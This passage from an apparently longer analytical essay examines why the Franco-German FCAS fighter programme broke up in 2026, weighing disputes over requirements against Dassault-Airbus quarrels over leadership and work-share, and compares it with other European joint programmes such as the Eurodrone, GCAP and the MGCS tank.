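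France kept looking for partners and approached Spain about the Rafale in 1987 and again in 1988, which counts against the idea that it had only ever wanted to delay a competitor. Spain had been content with 87-kilonewton engines in July 1985, the same thrust that France offered later that month, but it stayed with the Eurofighter. Spain got 13 per cent of the development work in the four-country programme, compared with the 10 per cent it would have had under the five-country plan.

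## The Franco-German fighter programme of 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the French and German governments agreed to look for a common successor to the Rafale and the Eurofighter. The German defence ministry's fact sheet *Future Combat Air System* (BMVg, 2018) cites Europe's earlier split into rival fighters as a reason to agree on a single design.

The French Senate report *FCAS* describes the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as three circles, with the joint fighter, called the New Generation Fighter, at the centre. The second circle adds drones that fly with the fighter, called remote carriers, and a "combat cloud", the network through which they all share data. The outer circle includes what each country already has, such as tankers, satellites and older fighters. The partners meant to develop the two inner circles together.

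France and Germany balanced leadership across two programmes, which Johanna Möhring, writing in Momtaz, describes as twins. France was to lead on the fighter programme, FCAS, and Germany on a new tank, the Main Ground Combat System. Defense News' *French officials stake out sovereign bits in Franco-German warplane bid* (2018) reports that everyone agreed Dassault would lead on the fighter within FCAS. Airbus claimed the lead on the links between all the parts. When a reporter asked whether that role should go to Airbus or to the French electronics firm Thales, the programme's French head, Major General Jean-Pascal Breton, said there would be "a European answer".

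Spain joined in 2019. The three defence ministers signed a letter of intent in February, and Spain approved the common requirements the same year. Airbus builds fighters in both Germany and Spain, so one firm now represented two of the three countries.

RUSI's *FCAS*, a 2026 commentary by Christoph Bergs and Linus Terhorst, dates the first phase of work to 2020 and Phase 1B, on concepts and technology, to 2022. In Phase 2 the firms were to build and fly a prototype fighter and two types of drone by the end of the decade. Under Breton's 2018 timetable, the partners would fix the final specification in 2030 and put the aircraft into service in 2040.

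### What the partners agreed in 2018

The common requirement was called the High Level Common Operational Requirements Document. General André Lanata, head of the French air force, and Lieutenant General Erhard Bühler, head of planning at the German defence ministry, signed it at an air show in Berlin on 26 April 2018. Tran (2026), in *From Fighter to Cloud*, writes that the chiefs of defence staff of France, Germany and Spain signed it, which may refer to the later version that included Spain. Airbus and Dassault had announced their partnership at the same show the day before the generals signed. Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, called the partnership an agreement in principle, according to Euronews' *France and Germany sign off on requirements of new fighter jet* (2018).

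In its fact sheet, the German ministry described the document as an abstract framework from which the partners would later derive specific requirements. It said the document did not settle how countries or firms would divide the roles and the work. The two governments had thus signed a statement of common military need but left most of the industrial bargaining for later.

According to the French Senate report, the document included both France's request for an aircraft that could land on a carrier, although Germany had no carrier, and the missions that the German air force carries out for NATO. The report's summary does not mention nuclear weapons, but one of Germany's NATO missions is nuclear, since German Tornados are stationed at the Büchel air base to carry American bombs. The report also observes that an aircraft meeting the widest range of needs would essentially be the one France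 needed, because French forces carry out the widest range of missions. Friedrich Merz later complained of much the same thing.

French officials said openly at a conference in Berlin in November 2018 that the new aircraft had to be able to fire nuclear weapons and fly from carriers. Defense News reported that France would probably exclude both requirements from the usual negotiations. Breton said that because of its policy on deterrence, France did not want other countries "to dictate to us what to do". He also said the nuclear role meant the fighter would have a pilot, at least at first.

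Germany needed neither capability. Its air force's project leader, Brigadier General Gerald Funke, compared the planned aircraft to a smartphone, with much the same hardware for everyone and different "apps" for each country. The comparison works for software and perhaps for weapons, but not for structural changes such as a stronger undercarriage. Still, if carrier use had added as little weight as it does to every Rafale, the extra weight would have been a nuisance for Germany but hardly a reason to build a different aircraft. It would have been a more serious problem if the size of the French carrier had limited the size of everyone's aircraft.

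### The dispute between Dassault and Airbus

The firms were at odds long before Merz commented on requirements. Wagner (2026), in *Vom FCAS zum GCAS?*, notes that as early as February 2021 press reports described rifts deep enough to need a crisis summit. Political leaders had to step in again before Phase 1B could start in 2022, to help the firms agree on work-share and access to each other's existing know-how. Phase 2 should have followed in 2025, but neither Dassault nor Airbus submitted the required bid. Ministers failed to resolve the matter that summer and autumn, and a joint statement promised by Christmas never appeared.

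According to Tran, Dassault wanted to manage the fighter independently, with Airbus as a subcontractor. Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted what it called "interdependency". These arrangements would lead to very different programmes, because Dassault could overrule Airbus in a disagreement about the wing if Airbus were a subcontractor, but would need its consent if the firms were interdependent.

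The choice of suppliers raised the same problem. DW's *Will Franco‑German differences sink €100bn fighter jet plan?* (2026) lists possible suppliers among the issues the firms were fighting over, along with the aircraft's specification and development. A prime contractor that chooses its own suppliers can pick firms it knows and trusts, which for Dassault would often mean those that had worked on the Rafale. The German and Spanish governments would then be paying for the aircraft without being able to ensure that work went to their own industries.

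The reported figures on work-share vary a good deal. Tran writes that Dassault demanded 51 per cent of Phase 2 because it considered it unfair that Airbus had two thirds of the work and Dassault one third. Airbus wanted the division of work, technology and management to reflect its presence in both Germany and Spain. The existing division gave France, Germany and Spain equal shares, but Airbus held both the German and Spanish shares, leaving Dassault with half as much work as Airbus on a fighter that Dassault was supposed to lead.

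A higher figure had appeared in July 2025. Reuters' *Germany plans to buy additional 15 F-35 fighter jets, Politico reports* (2025) mentions a report that France wanted 80 per cent, which would have scrapped the agreed division of tasks. The two figures may refer to different parts of the programme, and the higher one comes from a press report, not from Dassault.

The table shows what each figure would mean if the three countries paid equal amounts, Dassault were the only French firm involved, and German and Spanish firms shared the remaining work equally.

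| Dassault's share | German firms' share | Work for France per €1 it pays | Work for Germany per €1 it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| 51% | 24.5% | €1.53 | €0.74 |
| 80% | 10% | €2.40 | €0.30 |

Even at 51 per cent, Germany would have paid for a good deal of work in France. France could have paid more in return, but it was short of money. Élie Tenenbaum said in Momtaz that France had the know-how to build the fighter but could not afford it, while Germany had the money and could find other partners to supply the expertise it lacked.

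Dassault also did not want to share its know-how. In the same article, Daniel Fiott of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel wrote that Germany had long wanted to use FCAS to build up its own aeronautics industry and skills, and that this was one reason for Dassault's reluctance. In Breaking Defense's *‘SCAF is dead’* (SCAF is the French abbreviation for FCAS), Paul Lever, a former British ambassador to Germany, called the share of work Dassault wanted "grossly disproportionate" and said Trappier would not pass on secret engineering information. Both men may have been right, since Dassault feared training a competitor.

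Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French research institute IRIS blamed the governments for the original bargain. In a research note that Tran quotes, he wrote that in 2017 they had agreed to divide responsibilities equally under French leadership without asking whether those two terms were compatible. He would have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter because it had more expertise. A joint company might have given the firms a common interest, but he thought Dassault would have rejected the idea and Airbus would have considered taking Dassault over.

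### Pressure on the two governments

By 2025 German industry had less reason to accept the arrangement. RUSI notes that most German combat aircraft work is in Bavaria, whose governing party, the CSU, belongs to Merz's parliamentary bloc and was well placed to lobby for the firms. The car industry's troubles had made aircraft jobs more valuable to politicians. German tank makers were growing faster than they had in decades, so Berlin no longer needed to give way on the fighter to protect the tank. In November 2025 it emerged that German firms had set up the Combat Fighter System Nucleus, apparently to keep a national team together in case FCAS failed.

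Germany's largest industrial trade union and an aerospace lobby publicly proposed that the partners build two fighters, and Breaking Defense reported that these calls grew louder at the Munich Security Conference in mid-February 2026. Michael Schöllhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, told DW that ending up with two fighters "wouldn't be the end of the world". He said most of the rest of the programme, including the combat cloud and the drones, was working very well. Tran also reports that German industry, led by Airbus, lobbied against working with Dassault.

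In France, by contrast, the government put pressure on the firm, but only weakly. According to RUSI, President Macron had little political strength left and limited influence over Dassault. Dassault also had the Rafale to fall back on, and in February Macron was expected to conclude a sale of 114 of them to India. But the French union CGT said in a February newsletter that Dassault had stopped recruiting for its design office because the future of FCAS and several other projects was uncertain.

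### Merz's case and the replies to it

In a German podcast on 18 February 2026, Merz said that France wanted to build a single aircraft to the French specification, which was not the one Germany needed. DW quotes him as saying that this was "not a political dispute" but "a real problem in the requirement profile", and that the project could not continue unless the partners solved it. A government spokesman, quoted in Di Donfrancesco's *Merz rejects Franco-German fighter*, then softened the message by saying that Germany did not want to dissolve the partnership.

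In the same podcast Merz made a second argument, which fits badly with the first. Siebold reports that he asked whether Germany would still need a fighter with a pilot in 20 years, given the cost of developing one. If not, it would hardly matter whether the French version could land on a ship. The question dated back to at least 2018, when the German ministry was describing the future aircraft as "manned or optionally manned" and the partners had left open the option of a pilotless version.

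Merz's remarks on nuclear weapons were also hard to reconcile with his case. stol.it's *Merz schließt atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands aus* reports that he ruled out a German bomb but thought it conceivable in theory that German aircraft might one day carry British and French nuclear weapons, as they already do American ones. Étienne Marcuz of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique argued in Momtaz that a common fighter could have given Germany a latent ability to carry French weapons, and that Berlin had repeatedly shown interest in French protection in case the Americans left. Merz's two positions are compatible, because he had said only that the German forces did not need a nuclear-capable aircraft "right now", but an aircraft due in 2040 has to meet the needs of that time and later.

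Tenenbaum called the remark an excuse, but he still listed differing requirements as one of three obstacles. The others were mismatched timetables for buying aircraft and work-share, which he thought most important. Breaking Defense similarly described the claim of fundamentally different French and German requirements as a new political approach built on an older industrial dispute.

Other experts in the same survey took the difference more seriously. Elena Lazarou of the Greek research institute ELIAMEP, like Möhring and Luis Simón, traced it to strategy, and she added that Germany still plans its air power around NATO. Strategy explains well why the requirements differed, but less well why the difference became intolerable in 2026, because France already had nuclear weapons, a carrier and much the same idea of independence in 2017.

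Simón also wrote that as Germany rearms, it has less reason to "play second fiddle" in a large European programme.

### The decision of June 2026

In February, Macron was still arguing for a single European fighter, and Euronews (2026) quoted him on the advantages of "a common model". Another attempt to settle the dispute failed in mid-April. Merz and Macron met at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded they could not break the deadlock. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported the decision on 8 June, citing two German officials. The partners would keep the name FCAS for the combat cloud and other shared systems. Two days later, Merz presented the cloud as a great opportunity for a joint Franco-German project.

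Macron's office attributed the decision to Berlin, saying the German authorities believed "it was not possible to put further pressure on the companies concerned". Merz had given a different explanation in February. If Germany really needed another aircraft, pressure on Airbus and Dassault could have solved the problem only if the companies could have agreed to build two versions.

The French president had an interest in blaming Berlin and the firms, and the statement is a French account of German reasoning. But it fits Rinke's report that both leaders had tried for months to overcome the differences between the two companies. Rinke lists control of the programme, the technical specification and "widely differing requirements" among the causes.

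### France and Germany since June

France has begun work on a fighter of its own. In June the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the French Senate that the country could build one by 2040 (Boursorama, *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?*, 2026). *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the ministry will start the phase leading to a flying prototype in 2027 and the development of the production aircraft in 2029. Trappier expects the new fighter to be ready between 2033 and 2035, only four to six years after that development starts, so either he is optimistic or he has a less ambitious aircraft in mind.

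The main doubt is whether France can pay for a new fighter alone. Trappier had said in March that one would cost less than €50 billion, against about €100 billion for the whole of FCAS. But officials expect the French public deficit to reach 5.2 per cent of national income this year. Renaud Bellais of the Fondation Jean Jaurès, a French think tank, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Dassault and France because the country could not fund the development by itself. France is meanwhile speeding up work on an improved Rafale, the F5, and drones to fly with it (Newdick, 2026, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*).

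Foreign customers such as India or the United Arab Emirates could help with the cost. In Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026), Trappier says that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries but is open to cooperating with them. A partner could presumably supply money and parts and leave the design to Dassault.

Germany has not yet decided what to do. Within days of the break, Airbus and seven other firms formed an alliance, Team Gen 6, to build a fighter in Germany, and a group of Spanish firms joined them. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has since said that German industry could not manage such a project alone. In aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026) he promises to decide in principle between two options by the end of March 2027. Germany could join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, GCAP, an option the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered in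 October. Or Airbus could develop an aircraft for the early 2040s with other European partners, probably Spain and Sweden.

German officials and executives are again discussing these options in terms of requirements. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes a leaked paper in which defence ministry officials prefer Sweden and Spain, partly because those countries' military requirements are very similar to Germany's. The paper also suggests a joint company of Airbus and the Swedish fighter maker Saab. Linnemann warns that someone may have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries.

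Bergs and Terhorst had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Sweden in the spring. They wrote that its requirements traditionally differ from Germany's, since Sweden favours a compact aircraft that can operate from scattered sites and Germany relies on large main bases. The two countries' published designs also differ in load, performance and power. Neither country has an obvious source for the engine.

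In October, Schöllhorn told aero.de (*Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber*, 2026) that the GCAP aircraft would weigh 60 tonnes at take-off and so be "more of a bomber", whereas the German forces want a fighter to win control of the air. In the same interview he demanded real technology development for Airbus and said that the firm would not just make "the fin or a wing". The weight is a fair military concern, but raising it also suits Airbus, which would join GCAP after BAE Systems, Leonardo and their Japanese partner had taken the leading roles.

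At the end of November both options were still open. hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reports that Volker Mayer-Lay, the member of parliament who handles air force matters for Merz's party, favours Sweden and Spain, perhaps with Canada.

### What the timing shows

Both governments had known of the French requirements since the start in 2017, but the German claim that these requirements made a common aircraft impossible came late.

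A late objection can be honest, as Germany's was with the MBT-70 tank, but those partners had already built prototypes. The FCAS partners had not, and under Breton's timetable they would not fix the specification until 2030. The concept work that began in 2022 may have shown that the carrier equipment or the French missile had greater drawbacks for Germany than it had expected. If so, Merz did not mention it in the remarks that DW and stol.it quote. He named two capabilities but gave no figures for their effect on the aircraft's weight, range or cost.

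The order of events supports Tenenbaum's account. The chancellor said that the requirements were the problem only after the firms had failed to bid in 2025, ministers had failed to make them bid, and the promised statement had not appeared. The clearest public calls for a separate aircraft came from a union, an industry lobby and Airbus. In 2018 the German air force's project leader expected to settle the differences by modular design.

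As in 1985, accounts of the final months describe no offer that separated the two issues. France offered Germany neither an equal say over an aircraft that met French needs nor a Dassault-controlled version without the naval equipment. It is therefore impossible to say whether Merz would have dropped his objection for a better deal for Airbus. Germany's nine years in the programme suggest that he might have, because Germany accepted the same French needs for as long as it expected an equal share of the responsibilities.

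The third view discussed earlier, that control and requirements are hard to separate, fits the nuclear role especially well. Breton cited the nuclear deterrent as the reason France would not let others dictate to it. A government that depends on an aircraft to deliver its nuclear weapons has a strong military reason to control the design, and in France that meant control by Dassault. When Merz objected to a nuclear-capable fighter, he was therefore also objecting to a reason for French leadership. The carrier role gives France less reason to control the design, since a German firm could design the strong undercarriage it requires without learning nuclear secrets.

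On this evidence, Merz was right that the two countries needed somewhat different aircraft, and Tenenbaum was probably right that they would have accepted the difference if the firms had agreed. This is the middle version of the pretext claim; the strongest version fails because the needs Merz cited were real.

### What the F-35 and a larger budget changed

Germany's circumstances changed between 2017 and 2026, which gives Merz a better defence than the one he used. In 2022 Germany ordered 35 American F-35s. Tenenbaum argues that the two countries' purchasing schedules no longer match as a result, because the German air force now has a modern fighter for the next two decades.

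The head of the German air force wanted the F-35 before Germany ordered it. In December 2017, months after the launch of FCAS, he was pressing for the aircraft while the government defended the French project, according to Defense News' *Spat over the F-35 bubbles up in Germany* (2017). This is useful evidence because the F-35 would bring German designers very little work.

The F-35s will replace the Tornados, including in carrying American nuclear bombs, so Germany no longer has to worry about who will supply an aircraft for that mission in the 2030s. But the purchase did not create the difference Merz complained of. Defense News had reported in 2018, before the order, that Germany needed neither of the French capabilities.

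The F-35 doesn't remove the need for a new fighter either. Germany's F-35s replace 85 Tornados, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany denies reports of additional F-35 jet orders amid Franco-German industry tensions*. The joint fighter was meant to succeed the Eurofighter, and Germany has bought at least four times as many Eurofighters as F-35s. The government has kept looking for a sixth-generation fighter since June, which also suggests that Merz's doubts about needing one were not very strong.

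The purchase probably did more to strengthen Germany's outside option. An air force with 35 new aircraft can wait longer for the next one, and it can buy more from an existing production line. According to reports in 2025 and 2026, Germany was considering 15 more F-35s and later more than 35, although officials denied having made any such decision. The Defense Post's *Germany Considers F‑35 Jets Amid FCAS Deadlock* linked the later talks to frustration with FCAS.

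The larger defence budget worked in the same way. It made Germany a more attractive partner and, according to RUSI, encouraged both government and industry to take risks, but it provided no new information about which aircraft the country needed. RUSI was less sure how long this effect would last. Current spending plans run only to about the end of the parliamentary term and depend on borrowing, while a fighter takes much longer to develop.

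The hypothetical negotiation described earlier shows how this could lead a country to object late without being dishonest. Country B would stay in the programme as long as its loss from staying was no more than 5. Suppose an unwanted French requirement causes it a loss of 4, so it complains but stays. If the F-35 and a larger budget then improve its alternatives enough that it will accept a loss of no more than 3, it will leave over a requirement it has known about for nine years. The reason it gives will be true, even though its needs have not changed.

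But the calculation gives the same result if the loss of 4 comes from Dassault's control of the design. A better outside option makes a country less tolerant of everything it dislikes, so it can explain why Germany left in 2026 and not in 2018, but not which grievance mattered more. Germany may also have overrated its alternatives. In February, Luigi Scazzieri of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told Euronews that a purely German fighter was "highly unlikely", and Pistorius has since ruled one out.

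The choice due by March 2027 may give better evidence. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany in GCAP and suggested making it an observer, with no part in the design. The Italian government denied this and said that observer status would only be a first step towards full membership. If the GCAP countries offered Airbus a large role in the design and German officials then accepted a 60-tonne aircraft, their earlier objection to that weight would look like a pretext. If Germany turned down such an offer and chose a lighter aircraft with Sweden, that would be less informative, because Airbus could expect an even larger role in that project.

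## Whether agreeing on leadership and work-share ends requirement disputes

If the pretext claim is right, disputes over requirements should end, or at least become easier to settle, once the partners have agreed on leadership and work-share. If the disputes are really about military differences, such an agreement should change little. Five programmes with different arrangements allow a rough test.

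| Programme | Leadership | Division of work | Differences over requirements | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nEUROn (experimental drone) | Dassault | About half in France, the rest by partners' skills | Few, since no air force would use it | Flew in 2012, no joint successor |
| FREMM (frigate) | One lead firm in each country | Each country builds its own ships | Radar, guns, missiles | Both navies have their ships, in different versions |
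| GCAP (fighter) | Three equal partners in one company | Equal stakes in the company | Few in public, apart from the urgency of 2035 | Design continues |
| Eurodrone (surveillance drone) | Airbus in Germany | Airbus about 50%, Dassault 35%, Leonardo 15% in 2019 | Weight, engines, cost | France has shelved its purchases, Dassault is out |
| MGCS (tank) | Germany | Half each | Main gun | Delayed, future in doubt |

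### Settlements that lasted

The nEUROn had the clearest leader. In 2006 the French procurement agency placed a contract worth about €400 million on behalf of France, Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland, and France paid about half. Dassault was prime contractor and held design authority. It gave partner firms work that suited their existing skills. For example, Saab of Sweden built much of the fuselage and Alenia of Italy built the weapons bay. The aircraft first flew in December 2012 and later dropped a bomb in tests.

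No dispute over requirements stopped the nEUROn project, but the partners had little to dispute. They wanted to learn about stealth and about releasing weapons from an internal bay, and they could all learn from one aircraft. None of their air forces had to use it in combat, fit it into a fleet or pay for a hundred more. The partners also never had to turn the demonstrator into a common weapon. When France decided in 2024 to develop a combat drone to fly with the Rafale, it drew on the nEUROn but made the new aircraft a French project.

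The FREMM frigate is a better test because two navies had to use it. France and Italy ordered it through OCCAR in 2005, while they were still building their Horizon frigates. Each country had its own lead firm, shipyards and version of the ship. The French chose a different radar from the Italians and armed their ships with land-attack cruise missiles. Some of the Italian ships carry a much larger gun. The partners shared the basic design and some of the equipment, including the gas turbine and the sonar.

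When Britain left the Horizon frigate programme, it wanted a different radar and a larger ship than its partners did. France and Italy had a similar difference on the FREMM, but it did no harm. Each country had its own design leader, so each navy could decide what the common requirement left open without the other's consent. The two countries also exported separately, and both sold frigates to Egypt. Their arrangement fits the view that control and requirements are hard to separate.

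The Franco-Italian frigate program is weaker evidence for the middle version of the pretext claim. France and Italy settled the leadership but also stopped trying to agree on a single ship, and either step could explain the lack of disputes. They also gave up some of the savings, since each version needs its own tests and spare parts. Separate versions would be harder to build for a fighter, where a few hundred extra kilograms can require a larger engine, than for a frigate, which has room for a different radar.

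### The Eurodrone

The Eurodrone is a large drone that can watch an area for up to 40 hours and carry weapons. It comes closest to the case the pretext claim needs, because the partners agreed on a leader, the division of work and the specification before they signed the main contract. The French government said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that a study between 2016 and 2018 had led the four countries to agree on a specification that met France's operational need. When Airbus (2022) announced the contract for 20 systems, each with three aircraft, it signed as prime contractor on behalf of its Spanish branch, Dassault and Leonardo.

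France was not short of work. A 2019 report by the French Sénat put Dassault's share of the work at about 35 per cent, Leonardo's at 15 and Airbus's at 50. According to the trade publisher Shephard, France planned to buy 12 of the 60 drones (20 per cent) and Italy 15 (25 per cent). On these figures, Dassault had well over the share that juste retour would give France, and Leonardo had less than Italy was due. The work figures predate the contract, so the final shares may have been closer to each country's share of the orders.

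Avionews' *Eurodrone* (2025) reports that on 17 October 2025 the French armed forces ministry told its partners it intended to leave the programme anyway. The ministry said the drone cost too much, would arrive too late and was about twice as heavy as the American drones already in service. It also wanted the money for other programmes.

Hepher, Siebold and Loeve report in *Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say* that French senators had already called the drone heavy and expensive in 2019 and blamed disagreements over specifications. Much of the argument was about the engines. Germany wanted to fly the drone over its own towns, where a second engine gives some protection against a crash. According to AeroMorning, critics objected that two engines cost more to buy and maintain, burn more fuel and add weight, and that most competing drones have only one.

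France had accepted all this in 2022, but the kind of war it expected to fight then changed. When it helped write the specification, France was fighting insurgents in the Sahel, where a slow drone can circle for hours. An enemy with modern air defences can shoot such a drone down. Militarnyi's *France Negotiating Withdrawal from Eurodrone Program* quotes the head of the French air force calling the Eurodrone "yesterday's drone that we can get tomorrow". The 2022 settlement could not prevent this change and may have made it harder to respond. Airbus had lost some €10 billion on the A400M transport. Tran (2020), in *Audit Office Calls on France to Boost UAV Fleet*, reports that Airbus therefore wanted a binding agreement to freeze the Eurodrone's requirements.

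The signs described earlier mostly suggest that the French objection was real. The air force pressed for it, and Hepher and colleagues report that the air force was interested in the Aarok, a lighter drone made by the French start-up Turgis & Gaillard. The government was prepared to give up work for Dassault, its national champion, to get an aircraft the air force preferred. If it had invented the requirement to protect Dassault, it would have tried to keep that work.

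However, the Aarok is also French, so choosing it still favoured national industry. Money was also tight, and ntv's *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026) attributes the doubts about both the Eurodrone and the MGCS tank to French budget cuts. La France insoumise, a left-wing opposition group, argued in an amendment put to the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that the real reasons for the withdrawal were less well known than the programme's difficulties. Dassault's junior role may also have left the drone with few defenders in Paris. If Dassault had led the project, the government might have accepted the drone's weight, as the middle version would predict, but we can't tell from what happened.

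### How the Eurodrone's work-share came apart

The firms had trouble working together long before France gave notice. FlightGlobal reports that the programme missed a deadline for its preliminary design review in September 2023. The German defence ministry blamed "ongoing co-ordination issues" between Airbus and Dassault. Airbus was clearly in charge, but Dassault was responsible for flight control and mission communications, and Airbus could not finish the design without Dassault.

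The rule for dividing the work then caused a new dispute. In 2026 France's defence bill removed the money for buying Eurodrones until 2035. Under juste retour, which ties each country's share of the work to its share of the orders, that should mean less work for France. If France bought none and the other three kept their plans, Germany would be buying 44 per cent of the remaining 48 drones, Italy 31 per cent and Spain 25 per cent, and Dassault would be due no work. Dassault asked Airbus to compensate it for part of its investment. The Eurofighter partners had avoided this problem by keeping their shares of the work when they cut their orders.

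By July the dispute was public. Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, told a French Senate committee that "Airbus told us to get out," according to Reuters. *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone* (Jennings, 2026) reports that he also told senators the drone might be "a fairly easy target" in a future war. Trappier may well be right about the danger, since the French air force had similar doubts. But Dassault had helped develop the drone for years and had just lost its role, which gave it a reason to question the drone's military value. Supporters of the pretext claim would have treated the same criticism from a government as evidence for their view.

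France's position is less clear than the 2025 announcement suggested. At the Berlin air show in June 2026, an Airbus executive said that France was still a full partner: "we had four nations at the beginning, and we have four nations now" (Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*). By November, Dassault, France's national champion, had left the programme. La Lettre's *Eurodrone : Airbus et Dassault vont régler leurs comptes devant un tribunal arbitral* (2026) reports that the company has begun arbitration against Airbus, and that the French armed forces remain in the programme and will pay less because of the break.

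Germany has to pay about €800 million more for the Eurodrone, according to hartpunkt's *Deutschland muss rund 800 Millionen Euro für die Beschaffung der Eurodrone nachschießen* (2026). Karaiosifidis (2026), in *Eurodrone*, breaks this down into €291.3 million for 2027 and €507.6 million in commitments for later years. The official reasons are further design work and a new division of costs. Karaiosifidis thinks the new division probably has to do with France, but the published figures do not show how much of the increase comes from it.

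### Equal partners

GCAP and the MGCS both treat their members as equals, but their results so far have been very different. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the GCAP fighter's design authority. Edgewing and the intergovernmental agency that oversees it are both headquartered in Britain, but the governments shared out the senior posts, so Edgewing's first chief executive was Italian and the agency's was Japanese.

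The three countries have had no public quarrel about weight or range like the one that divided the Europeans in 1985. The equal shares may have little to do with this, because Britain and Japan had each begun work on a large twin-engined fighter before they joined forces, so each chose a partner that already wanted something similar. The three countries have argued about technology instead. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was withholding some technology from its partners, so Italy still felt that it lacked equal control even though it had an equal stake in the company.

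The agreement has also not faced its hardest test, because the partners have no prototype yet. On the MBT-70, the prototypes exposed the compromise. A new member could upset the agreement sooner. Euronews' *Airbus vise un accord sur le chasseur UK-Japon-Italie* (2026) reported in October that Airbus was seeking a deal on the fighter. In their RUSI commentary, Bergs and Terhorst expected German industry to insist on at least an equal share and a large say over technical requirements, which would mean renegotiating both. When Spain joined FCAS, the firms had to reopen agreements they had already made, according to the German research institute DGAP.

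Germany leads the MGCS and splits the work equally with France. In 2024 their defence ministers divided the project into eight areas, and a year later four firms set up a joint company with equal stakes: the German and French halves of the tank maker KNDS, Rheinmetall of Germany and Thales of France. These agreements did not settle which gun the tank would have. Rheinmetall has developed a 130-millimetre gun and KNDS France a 140-millimetre one.

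If two guns have the same barrel length and gas pressure, the energy they give a shell grows with the area of the bore. The larger gun would therefore deliver

(140 / 130)² ≈ 1.16

times as much energy, or 16 per cent more. It also needs bigger rounds, so the tank can carry fewer of them. An army could honestly prefer either. But once the requirement names a calibre, one of the firms loses the most important weapon contract on the tank, and an equal split of the total work does not help much, because the tank has only one main gun. The partners could give the loser other work of the same value, but not the experience of designing the next gun.

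The dispute over the gun has not broken up the project so far. By June 2026 the tank was running late, and ntv described its future as at least doubtful because of the French budget. An agreement on work-share would be of little use if France couldn't afford its half.

### What the settlements cost

Critics say that to reach such agreements, governments give work to firms that do it badly. If the estimate cited earlier is right, rigid juste retour adds 33 to 100 per cent to the cost of a programme. Moravcsik thought the disadvantages were "greatly exaggerated". He accepted that juste retour works like a cartel, in which firms divide the market instead of competing for it. But he reported that the Tornado came in no more than 10 to 15 per cent over budget after adjusting for inflation, exchange rates and changes in specification, and that its administration employed at most 300 people, plus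 30 to 50 in each country. On average, joint European projects took only slightly longer than national ones.

These figures address only part of the criticism. An overrun measures how far the cost exceeded the budget, and the Tornado's budget already included the cost of several assembly lines and of firms learning work that others could do. A programme can stay within 10 per cent of its budget and still cost 50 per cent more than it needed to. Moravcsik's comparison of joint and national fighters by cost and performance is more relevant, though it covers few aircraft.

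His stronger argument is that the alternative, free competition, would soon leave Europe with one or two fighter makers, which could then raise their prices. Maintaining two competing designs is also expensive. Each of the two American teams then competing to build an advanced fighter was spending about $800 million on its prototype. He estimated that competition would save at most 10 per cent of equipment costs. He therefore recommended juste retour only for weapons that cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion to develop, in 1990 prices. He preferred competing international teams for systems costing $500 million to $2 billion, and something close to ordinary trade for cheaper items.

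The "best athlete" rule is another alternative. It gives each task to the firm that can do it best, whatever its country has paid. Suppose two countries each pay half of a programme with four equal work packages, and their firms would charge these amounts:

| Work package | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controls | 100 | 150 |
| Wing | 100 | 120 |
| Landing gear | 100 | 110 |
| Fuselage | 100 | 105 |

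Under the best athlete rule, Firm A does everything for 400. If each firm must have two packages, it is cheapest to give B the landing gear and the fuselage, which raises the total to 415, about 4 per cent above the original 400. But B's government may want its engineers to learn flight controls. If B takes flight controls and the fuselage instead, the total is 455, about 14 per cent above the original 400.

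So the cost of juste retour depends a good deal on how the partners apply it, which may be one reason estimates differ so widely. Dividing the work equally can be fairly cheap, but giving each partner an equal share of the most advanced work costs more. Moravcsik noted that negotiators generally tried to spread the demanding tasks fairly. Some of the extra cost also buys experience. Firm B will be better at flight controls next time, and West Germany wanted this kind of benefit when it insisted on building the Tornado's wing-carrying section.

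The example also shows the political problem with the best athlete rule. Country B would pay 200 and get no work, so it would probably leave. The rule is easier to accept when the partners are good at different things or have little at stake. Both were true of the nEUROn, where no country's future as an aircraft maker depended on a single €400 million demonstrator. On a fighter, the firm that led the last design will usually be the best candidate to lead the next, and its partners will never catch up.

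Someone also has to judge which firm is best, and that judgment depends on the requirement. A firm experienced in carrier aircraft has a stronger claim to lead if the fighter must land on ships. The rule can therefore give firms a new reason to argue about requirements.

A clear leader can still save money. According to Airbus' *A new class of multi-mission RPAS*, workers in Spain put together the Eurodrone's fuselages and send them to a single final assembly line in Germany. The Eurofighter has four. The Eurodrone partners thus avoided one of the best-known expenses of earlier programmes, though one partner still considered the drone too expensive.

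### Why five programmes can't settle the matter

Five programmes are too few to separate the effect of leadership from the other differences between a frigate programme and a fighter programme. France took part in four of the five, and its budget problems affected two. Any pattern among them may therefore be due to France as much as to leadership.

Failed programmes also get more attention than successful ones. When a partner leaves, ministers explain the departure to parliament and reporters look for someone to blame, but few people write about a programme whose members agree. Moravcsik counted close to 75 per cent of European missiles in 1990 as products of joint development or production, yet very few of them appear in arguments about why European cooperation fails. A fair sample would include them and probably make disputes over requirements look less common and less dangerous.

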